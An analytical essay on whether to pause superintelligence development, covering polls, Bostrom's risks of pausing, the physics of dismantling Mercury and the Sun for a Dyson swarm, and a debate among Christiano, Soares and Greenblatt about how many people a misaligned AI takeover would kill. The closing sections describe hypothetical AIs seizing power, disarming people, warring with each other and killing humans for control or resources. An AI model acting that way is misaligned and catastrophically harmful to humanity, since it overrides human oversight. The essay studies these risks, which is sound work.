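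| Pollster | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Ways to develop superhuman AI | 64%: never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable (30% said never). 16%: through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
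| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, lasting until research proves such systems safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether companies should have to show that they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it | 82% yes, 8% no |

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, summed up its poll by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That reading is generous, because the 95% must include many of the people who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, as well as people with no clear opinion.

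The figures are much stronger evidence of public support for delaying superintelligence than for never building it. Only three in ten adults wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI, and likely voters preferred a ban only when the alternative was no rules at all. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll, describes the same preference for slowing AI development without stopping it.

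Some caution about these numbers is reasonable, because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. But pollsters that don't campaign for regulation find similar unease about the speed of AI development. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports almost the same result from an AP-NORC poll released in October 2026, in which 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slow".

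None of these pollsters asked about Bostrom's bargain, meaning what risk people would accept in return for a much longer life, so Häggström's guess about their answer is untested. Bryson Gillette asked about benefits and risks separately. About 58% of adults called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to, so many must have said both. A third of adults in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, see a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction. All of these polls also surveyed only Americans, whereas Häggström wants the consent of the world.

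In Bostrom's model, the old should want superintelligence soonest, but some survey results suggest they are more cautious than the young. Of the adults who rejected superhuman AI or wanted proof of safety first, 45% were 55 or older, while those willing to go ahead were disproportionately under 35. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. However, the AP-NORC and ABC polls found more worry among the young, so the pattern for AI in general is unclear. Bostrom anticipated that people's stated wishes might not match their interests as he models them. Old people may think AI is more dangerous than the young do, or they may care more about a grandchild's next seventy years than about their own remaining years.

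### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom himself recommends a short pause once AGI exists, but he lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most concern the timing or enforcement of a pause, or the risk that it would push AI development elsewhere, militarise it or become permanent.

A pause that comes too early may look pointless, and people will then be less willing to pause when it would help. Similarly, if campaigners warn of disaster, nobody listens and no disaster happens, people will take the next warning less seriously. If governments halted the training of large AI models for ten years while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the halt ended, instead of the steady progress that lets people adapt. If the halt lasted long enough, dangerous models might run on ordinary home computers, where no government could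 control them.

A pause could also push AI development underground, or to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries, and parties to an international agreement would have a reason to cheat. If a government exempts national security, development may shift from civilian companies to the armed forces, which are less transparent and more interested in destructive uses. Calls for a pause might start an arms race by persuading governments that the technology is very important.

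A pause that nobody can evade needs a powerful authority to enforce it, and Bostrom worries that this could push the world towards totalitarianism. But if the rules are badly written, companies may comply with them without making anything safer.

A brief moratorium could become permanent without anybody choosing that. Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge might postpone it again. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. It could happen even if each decision-maker was consistent. If the decision always rests with people who are neither very old nor very ill, each new group will have its own good reasons to wait another few decades.

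The list gives no probabilities, and some of its dangers could arise without a pause. Governments may also militarise AI during a race, for example. The list is most useful for showing that the remedies conflict, since enforcement strong enough to keep the work from moving elsewhere also makes it harder ever to start again.

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. He is most comfortable with a leading company voluntarily slowing down and using up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, but it risks bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban with real inspections might prevent countries from moving the work into military programmes, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

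By his own numbers, the voluntary pause looks inadequate. He says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. But the best pause in his scenarios is often 1.3 years, and sometimes more than six, so a leader acting alone would usually have to end its pause too soon. He does mention an alternative, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

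Bostrom and Häggström also disagree about how to get a pause. Häggström wants to mobilise what he calls a silent majority to put pressure on companies and politicians. A pause won this way would have more democratic legitimacy than one that officials design for practical reasons, but Bostrom thinks a moratorium that comes from a mass movement against AI is more likely to last too long.

### The argument over pace in 2026

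At the start of 2026, the people asking AI companies to slow down were mostly outsiders. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacked Bostrom, and also attacked Amodei for insisting on pressing ahead after describing the dangers of AI at length in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei.

By September Amodei was arguing for restraint. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter by AI company employees. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

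That commitment is useful but modest. Like the tests in Bostrom's model, evaluators inside a company can reveal that an AI system is dangerous, but they slow development only if the company acts on what they find. Coordination would require more from the companies, and neither Amodei nor Altman could promise it alone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, a step close to the voluntary pause Bostrom prefers.

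The US government has resisted a slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump fears that it would give China an advantage. Häggström had already answered that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a fair reply if both governments believe the danger is real, but a government that thinks the danger is small may still race. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes. After meeting technology leaders at the White House in September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, though the agreement is voluntary and has no legal force.

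Later in the year, Amodei proposed legislation that went beyond self-policing, and the AP-NORC poll suggests that many voters also want more than that. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

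## Whether planets could be turned into energy collectors, and how fast

The fear that a superintelligence would take the Sun and the planets assumes that it could. Physics sets a minimum on the energy this would take and a maximum on how fast anyone could do it without melting the equipment, but we can't use it to predict what a superintelligence would want.

"Converting planets to energy" can mean using their matter to build solar collectors, or turning the matter itself into energy, as Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² allows. Building the collectors would be familiar engineering on an enormous scale, but nobody knows how to convert a planet's mass into energy.

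### The energy needed and the energy available

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Pulling a planet apart requires lifting every piece of it against the gravity of the rest. For a planet of mass *M*, radius *R* and uniform density, this takes 3*GM*²/5*R* of energy, where *G* is the gravitational constant. The energy equivalent of the planet's mass is *Mc*², where *c* is the speed of light.

| | Mercury | Earth |
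|---|---|---|
| Energy to pull it apart | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 2.2 × 10³² J |
| The same, as time at the Sun's full output | 80 minutes | One week |
| Energy locked in its mass | 3.0 × 10⁴⁰ J | 5.4 × 10⁴¹ J |
| The same, as time at the Sun's full output | 2.5 million years | 45 million years |

The 80 minutes and the week are lower bounds, because they leave out wasted energy and the energy needed to crush rock, separate metals and make anything from them. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assumed that a third of the sunlight would arrive as usable power and a tenth of that power would go into lifting material. At those rates, Mercury would take about 40 hours and Earth almost seven months. Even these times apply only to somebody who already controls the Sun's entire output, which is the goal of dismantling a planet.

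Fission converts only about 0.09% of its fuel's mass into energy, and the easiest fusion reaction only about 0.4%. Earth is also poor fuel because about a third of it is iron, which releases no energy through either process.

A small black hole could in theory do much better. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate their mass away, and that smaller ones do it faster. By the standard formula, a black hole of a million tonnes would give off at least 3.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, and four grams of rock a second would replace the mass it lost. But it would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton, so forcing the rock into it would be extremely hard. Matching the Sun's output would take about a trillion of these black holes. Nobody has made a black hole or detected this radiation from one.

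A superintelligence that could wait millions of years would not need to convert a planet's mass directly into energy. Collectors that turned a third of the Sun's light into useful power would take about 7.4 million years to deliver as much energy as Mercury's whole mass contains, and the Sun has roughly five billion years left.

### Taking Mercury apart

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to sharpen the old puzzle of why we see no aliens by showing that a civilisation only somewhat more advanced than ours could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They used exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics permits but nobody can yet build. They assumed that people will eventually copy anything nature does, including self-reproduction, and automate any task they can perform.

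Armstrong and Sandberg planned to put a Dyson swarm at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. The construction works as a loop:

1. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface powers the first mine.
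2. A tenth of the usable power drives electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space at a cost of about nine megajoules per kilogram.
3. Factories take five years to turn the usable half of the material into collectors and place them in orbit.
4. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where it lifts more material.

A square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about nine billion watts. A third of this is usable, and a tenth of the usable power goes into lifting material off the planet, which is enough to launch 34 kilograms a second. In five years, that would send up material for nearly 700 more square kilometres of collectors, each of which would support another 700. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that this feedback would consume Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

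Armstrong and Sandberg said the details hardly matter as long as the loop works, and they are mostly right. If the factories took 50 years instead of five, the job would still take only two or three centuries. But the calculation treats energy as the only bottleneck and assumes that mines, robots, refineries and launchers multiply as fast as the collectors do. The 31-year estimate also starts only once self-copying industry exists, which they expected "over the next few millennia".

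Once the swarm was finished, they would launch von Neumann probes. They assumed that each probe's self-copying payload, the replicator, would weigh 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about a gram can grow into a large structure. Fixed launchers would fire the probes, so the probes would need rockets only to slow down on arrival.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
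|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title therefore depend on the tiny replicator, which nobody knows how to build. The 500-tonne version comes from a 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself. If the tiny one is possible, a machine would not need a complete swarm to colonise the universe, because a swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light could supply the energy for the fusion launches in 25 days.

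### Taking matter from the Sun

The Sun contains more than 99% of the solar system's mass, and that mass might be more useful to a machine than the Sun's light. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that the number of operations a computer can perform per second is limited by its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. In principle, computers that avoid erasing information could run on very little power, so the scarce resource would be matter to build them from. The Sun also permanently uses up the hydrogen it burns, while matter built into computers could later be turned into something else. An advanced AI would then have good reason to take at least half of the Sun, perhaps within 10,000 years.

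Sunlight alone could not supply enough power to take the Sun apart in 10,000 years. By the formula used for planets, the energy required equals about 20 million years of the Sun's output. (The true figure is higher because the Sun is densest in the middle, although the heat already inside it would supply part of the energy.) But fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms off the Sun's surface, so a machine could fuse some of the hydrogen it removed to power the removal of the rest.

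To finish within 10,000 years, the project would have to run its reactors at about 2,000 times the Sun's present output. If even 1% of that escaped as heat, the planets would receive as much energy as they would from 20 Suns. The project would not violate the laws of physics, but the 10,000-year figure is a guess about how quickly technology will advance and is not based on an engineering design.

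### How fast automated industry could grow

Industry on Earth has to produce a self-copying mine before anyone can put it on Mercury. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast industry could expand if AI and robots did all the work. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

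Growth could be fast because machines could build their own workforce. Today there is little point in building far more factories than people can staff, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything it produces. The first years would still be slow because few robots exist now, and electricity generation would take about four years to double.

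In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder then asked how much faster energy production could grow with better technology. He works from the energy payback time, which is the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. A solar economy cannot double much faster than the payback time of its panels. For today's panels that is about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors.

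Binder's panel would last one year. It is a plastic film that rolls out across the ground like the sheeting farmers use to cover soil, with two light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Including iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to make. Binder then added the energy needed to build the factories and accounted for supply-chain delays, which gave this design a shortest doubling time of 16 days. Across his four designs, the shortest doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days.

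These figures are for energy production alone. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could limit growth more than energy does. His tables support this. They show that today's economy would double in about seven months if it ran at full capacity with automated labour, and that free energy would shorten this only to about five and a half. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, well short of a year.

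The Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, includes the fair caveat that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives reasons to expect factories to lag behind software. A company can copy a trained AI system almost at once, but a robot that builds robots needs time to make each one, and robots improve more slowly than AI algorithms do.

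People who forecast a Dyson swarm within a few years of superintelligence have mostly studied the AI half of the question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for studies of the engineering half, in which researchers would choose a specific technology, state how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimate how long those workers would need. Epoch AI could name only one public example, Binder's solar design.

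Epoch AI estimates the minimum a superintelligence could do by asking what a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build in five years, since a billion smarter AIs could build it too. This is its answer to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. The method has worked before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were listed. The method also can't show that a task is impossible for a superintelligence, because smarter AIs might manage what expert-level AIs could not.

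### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and in space it can lose that heat only by radiating it. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, applies this to the 31-year schedule. A surface of area *A* and temperature *T* radiates σ*AT*⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. If the Sun's full output reached Mercury and became heat there, the surface would settle at about 97,000 K, and no solid survives much above 4,000 K.

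So the planet's temperature limits how much power the launchers can use. The times below follow from the same formula. In the blogger's version, half of the power becomes heat. Armstrong and Sandberg put only a tenth of the power into lifting, so up to nine-tenths could become heat on Mercury.

| Surface temperature | Effect | Time to dismantle Mercury, half becoming heat | Time, nine-tenths becoming heat |
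|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Iron and rock stay solid | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 53 years | 480 years |

This is a serious correction to the 31-year estimate, but there are ways around it. thequantummilkman suggests thinner collectors, which would require much less of the planet. Removing 1% of Mercury takes only about 1.7% of the energy needed to remove all of it, and would take 14 years at 2,000 K if half the power becomes heat. That would supply the whole swarm with iron sheets 0.005 mm thick, which is thicker than the film Armstrong and Sandberg envisaged for their mirrors. Asteroids would help too, since small bodies have far more surface for their mass and much weaker gravity.

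The blogger's suggestion of boiling the planet away by pointing mirrors at it also fails, because mirrors can never make an object hotter than the surface of the Sun, about 5,800 K. Delivering more power than that allows would require first converting the sunlight into electricity or a microwave beam.

Heat also limits how fast machines could consume the living world. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied "ecophagy", the consumption of the biosphere by microscopic robots that turn it into copies of themselves. If each robot copied itself in 100 seconds and the robots started out spread evenly, they could finish in about two hours. But according to Freitas, processing a kilogram of living matter takes about 100 megajoules. All life on Earth weighs some 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so processing it all would take 5 × 10²³ joules. Over 20 months,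 that would add heat equal to about 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and he estimated a warming of about 4°C. If the robots finished in a week, they would give off almost five times as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun.

Freitas concluded that people would notice in time to respond, but that is less reassuring if a superintelligence has already disarmed them. Peter McCluskey also objected that the robots could kill living things before digesting most of their matter. If they converted a tenth of the living matter and stored the rest, destruction might spread ten times faster for the same heat.

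Freitas was much less worried about rock, because it contains almost no energy that a microscopic robot could use. Natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, and he thought such robots would need at least 100,000 watts. A machine that received power beamed from a solar swarm would not need to get its energy from the rock.

### Collisions and materials

A complete Dyson swarm has to cover the Sun from every direction, so its collectors need orbits at every angle, and those orbits tend to cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long a swarm would last if nobody steered it. In a thick swarm with random orbits, a collector can expect its first collision after about one orbital period divided by 2π*F*, where *F* is the fraction of the Sun's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance, *F* is 1 and the expected time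 is 58 days. Fragments from each crash would cause more crashes, and Lacki estimates that this cascade would grind the swarm down in little more than two days.

Careful builders would arrange the orbits in belts that do not cross and correct them constantly. Armstrong and Sandberg thought collisions were no major difficulty because the collectors would have plenty of energy for steering. Lacki's result shows how reliable that steering must be, though it does not refute them. *Dust to Dust* (2026) makes the same point about abandoned swarms, which cannot repair themselves or dodge the debris. A swarm that blocks 1% of the light would last a hundred times as long before its first collisions as one that blocks all of it.

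Whether Mercury could supply enough material depends on the design. Mirrors can be made of iron, which makes up much of Mercury, but solar cells need other elements. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that a partial sphere of silicon cells at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4% of the Sun's power and use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. That is more than the mass of all the silicate rock in Mercury, and silicon is only part of that rock, so this design would require mining a bigger planet.

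On Earth, Binder's panels would run into shortages much earlier. At about 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present power use, they would exhaust the known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains more iodine, and he thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

### What physics excludes and what nobody has shown

Physical limits rule out some versions of the scenario. No known material is strong enough for a rigid shell around the Sun. Solid equipment on Mercury could not use anything close to the Sun's full output, and a dense swarm would not survive without steering. These limits don't rule out building a well-maintained Dyson swarm, or removing enough of Mercury to build one, within decades or centuries of the first self-copying mine.

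The main missing technology is self-copying mining equipment. NASA published a design for a self-copying lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built a machine that can land on bare rock and make a complete copy of itself, including its chips. Bacteria and algae prove that self-copying is possible, and some algae double in a couple of hours, but they don't smelt iron or generate electricity. Human industry as a whole also reproduces itself, but it uses millions of workers and the resources of an entire planet. The largest unknown in every estimate here is how small and fast such a system could become without people, and it matters far more than the strength of Mercury's gravity.

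### When Earth would become uninhabitable

If the build-out began on Earth and nobody protected the planet, people would be in trouble long before a swarm surrounded the Sun. The world now uses about 18 terawatts. By Binder's figures, his panels would cover all the land on Earth at about 6,000 terawatts, just over eight doublings of current use.

| Power use reaches | Doublings from today | Doubling every 16 days | Every year | Every two years |
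|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on all land | 8.4 | 4 months | 8 years | 17 years |
| As much as the sunlight Earth absorbs | 12.7 | 7 months | 13 years | 25 years |
| The Sun's full output | 44 | 2 years | 44 years | 89 years |

These times assume steady growth from the start, so they are not forecasts, and the 16-day column applies only if energy is the only limit on industry. The order of events is more reliable than the dates. No farmland would be left after the first fifth of the doublings.

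Using more energy than sunlight brings to Earth would require nuclear power or energy from space, which would heat the planet. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in the 1960s, in a passage quoted in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), that at the growth rate of the time, heat from human energy use would be comparable to the heat from the Sun within two hundred years. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put the sunlight reaching Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, of which Earth absorbs about 70%. Adding heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by about 7°C, and adding heat equal to all of it would raise the average temperature to nearly 70°C, even without any additional greenhouse effect.

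The boiling oceans in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would come later still. Boiling them would take about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules, more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth in 600 years. A complete swarm of collectors could supply that energy in half a minute.

If the industry began on Mercury instead, Earth might be unaffected until near the end. The effect would then depend on where the energy went. If the machines used it close to the Sun, almost all of it would leave as infrared, so Earth would stay roughly as warm as now, but in permanent darkness that would kill its plants. If they sent a third of it away, for example to launch probes, Earth would cool by about 28°C, and spreading ice would then cool it further. Soares's frozen Earth therefore requires a swarm that exports much of its energy or reflects it elsewhere. A swarm outside Earth's orbit would leave the planet in sunlight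 but warm it, by less than 3°C in Peters's partial version.

People would have little time to react. A swarm that dims the Sun by 1% is fewer than seven doublings from blocking it completely.

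## Whether an uncaring superintelligence would leave Earth habitable

Christiano objected that a machine might spare Earth even if it valued people only very slightly, because it would have to give up so little. In a 2023 comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He therefore thought the argument should be about whether an AI would care even faintly whether people live or die, which Soares's post barely discussed.

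### The price is mostly delay

Yudkowsky's $77 comparison is about the value of sunlight, but a machine trying to acquire the whole reachable universe has little use for the sunlight that reaches Earth. If each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies has about 100 billion stars, the Sun is one star in 2 × 10²¹. Time matters more to such a machine than that sunlight does, because galaxies keep moving out of reach while it waits.

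Very fast industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate, and Christiano thought this was a much more plausible way for people to die than a Dyson swarm. To keep Earth livable, a superintelligence would have to build more slowly or do more of its building on the Moon and Mercury. Christiano guessed that this would delay it by about a month.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made similar guesses in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and the discussion that followed. He thought that moving everyone into shelters would probably take less than a month. Preserving Earth's environment would probably cost less than a year, and in any case less than three. Ord's rate for the loss of galaxies, one part in 5.5 billion a year, turns these delays into prices:

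| What the machine does | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters people but ruins Earth | 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion | 0.3 |
| Keeps Earth habitable | 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3.6 |
| Keeps Earth habitable, with a longer delay | 3 years | 1 part in 1.8 billion | 11 |

Keeping people alive would take fewer resources than keeping Earth habitable. A machine that cared only very slightly about people might boil the oceans and leave them in shelters. It might also upload their minds, which Greenblatt thought could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

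Soares had also argued that killing people would be easier than watching them to make sure they didn't build a rival superintelligence. Another participant replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. Even if guarding each person took a thousand times as much power as a human body uses, guarding eight billion people would take 800 terawatts, about two trillionths of the Sun's output. But this reply works only for a superintelligence that has already won, because one still fighting for control may not have guards to spare.

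### Why a machine might care a little

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Most people also care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thought humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to such creatures, so he found it odd to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

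In a later exchange with Soares, he acknowledged that humans are only one example, but he saw no good reason to think they were unusually kind. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and to appear kind, which could leave a trace of real concern. A concern that small would hardly affect an AI's performance, so training would have little tendency to remove it. He conceded that kindness would eventually disappear if training went on long enough in situations where it was a serious handicap.

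An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if somebody else would reward it for doing so. Christiano and Greenblatt discuss several ways this could happen:

- Aliens who care about other species might one day pay for living humans, or for the information needed to recreate them.
- If humans kept control of AI in some other part of reality, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat people well. A real AI that had just won would not know whether it was in such a simulation.
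- An AI might treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents far away will choose. It could then give some weight to their values in the hope that they do the same for its own. This idea is known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

These arguments are speculative and depend on the AI accepting unusual ideas about decision-making. Soares told Christiano that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. He considered a sale to aliens plausible, but elsewhere he argued that anyone who wanted to buy human survival would have to outbid everyone who wanted something else, such as giant gold obelisks. Sparing humans would take few resources, which helps Christiano because a single interested buyer might be enough, but the highest bidder might want frozen humans rather than living ones.

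Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. He thought the most likely reason was a war between powerful AI systems. Delaying a few days to spare people would matter little to the AIs as a group, but it could make one of them lose the war. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people to win control or to carry out a threat. Other AIs might dislike humans, be too impatient to wait a month, or want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. He thought each of these dangers was more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it did not care about them at all.

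By September 2026 Christiano was more worried that a takeover might come soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" and warned that most people could die. That warning is compatible with his earlier 50% estimate, which is the chance of mass death if a takeover happens, not the chance of a takeover.

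### Where Christiano and Soares disagree

Soares answered that his post was about a completely indifferent AI, and he added a sentence at the top to make this clear. He said he had not thought much about the separate question of whether a real AI would be indifferent. Christiano's numbers do not refute the post's narrow claim, because a machine that gives no weight to human survival would not devote even a trillionth of its resources to it. Greenblatt agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die. For much of the exchange, Soares and Christiano were therefore addressing different questions, since Soares was explaining what indifference would lead to and Christiano was disputing how likely it is.

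Christiano and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about actual people and so keep them alive. Christiano could accept a probability as low as 50% but not 10%. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation and discard the originals. He therefore considers slight concern almost as hard to instil as full alignment. He also thought that most of the many ways a machine could "satisfy people's preferences" would end badly. For example, it might grant a person's every wish until that person is unrecognisable.

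Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is more robust than that. Someone who wants to help a weaker creature will usually try something else if it hates the proposed help. Killing people against their will is an especially easy mistake for such a helper to avoid. I find this convincing for a machine that cares about what people want, but Soares's objection still applies to one that only likes having something human-shaped around. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people alive but warp them, and he was unsure whether he was more than 90% confident in the worse outcome.

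A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a month's delay may sacrifice only one part in 66 billion, but that is still about a third of a galaxy, or 30 billion stars. If a machine values each star equally and would give up a thousand stars to save humanity, it will refuse to give up 30 billion. The commenter compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than set aside 1% for apples.

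Greenblatt answered that he meant a machine that would devote a small share of its resources to people, however large those resources became. Humans often care in this way, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people would refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But the commenter's objection shows that "caring a little" is ambiguous. Sparing people would take only a small share of the machine's resources, but that protects them only if its concern for them grows with its resources, or if it values each additional galaxy less than the last. Nobody knows whether training tends to produce either.

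Two further disagreements are about what the warning should say. Soares counts it as death if a machine destroys people's bodies and later runs copies of their brains, and he thinks most people would agree. He also cares much more about the long future than about whether a few humans survive, so he saw little need to qualify the claim that everyone dies. One participant objected that most people care more about their families than about distant galaxies. He said that telling them death is nearly certain, if it is not, would be like climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares doubted that people would still have those priorities after thinking it over.

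### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tried to put a number on each way people could die. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and did not get it through deals with humans that they later honoured. His definition of death includes drastic changes to a person's mind without consent. It also includes uploading, unless the person consents or would be content with it on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

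| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| Deliberate killing for its own sake | 8% | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial growth has not already caused extinction. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is:

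0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

which he rounds to 50%. This matches Christiano's figure, but Christiano was estimating the chance that billions die, and Greenblatt the average share of people killed.

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial growth starts from an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small reason to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade. He then allows a 20% chance that a small reason is not enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month matters a great deal to them, or locked in an industrial race in which none of them can risk slowing down. They might also give saving humans such a low priority that they never get round to it, as people do with their own minor intentions. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs might care much more or might not want to expand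 quickly.

To estimate how many people would die in the takeover itself, Greenblatt drew partly on human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the population. A reader objected that people who seize a country normally want somebody to rule and trade with, whereas an AI with enough robots would not. Greenblatt replied that an AI could gain power gradually, and that mass killing along the way might provoke resistance. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that the death toll depends heavily on how strong the AI is when it tries to take over, because an AI that can barely win has more reason to kill.

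Greenblatt called these "low-effort notes", and he has revised his estimates both up and down. In a comment under Soares's post, apparently written by Greenblatt, he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to 20%. After the 2025 discussion he became slightly more pessimistic, raising the chance that industrial growth kills most people from 25% to about 35% and putting the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

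### Higher estimates

One reader of Redwood Research's post saw at most a 10 to 15% chance that AIs would care even a little. The reader saw only a 1% chance that they would learn to care through training, reasoning that getting a machine to care about actual humans would require alignment work good enough to have prevented the takeover. If 15% replaces Greenblatt's 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little, and the rest of his basic calculation stays the same, the chance that people survive industrial growth is only 12%. His estimate is therefore optimistic almost entirely because of the 85% figure.

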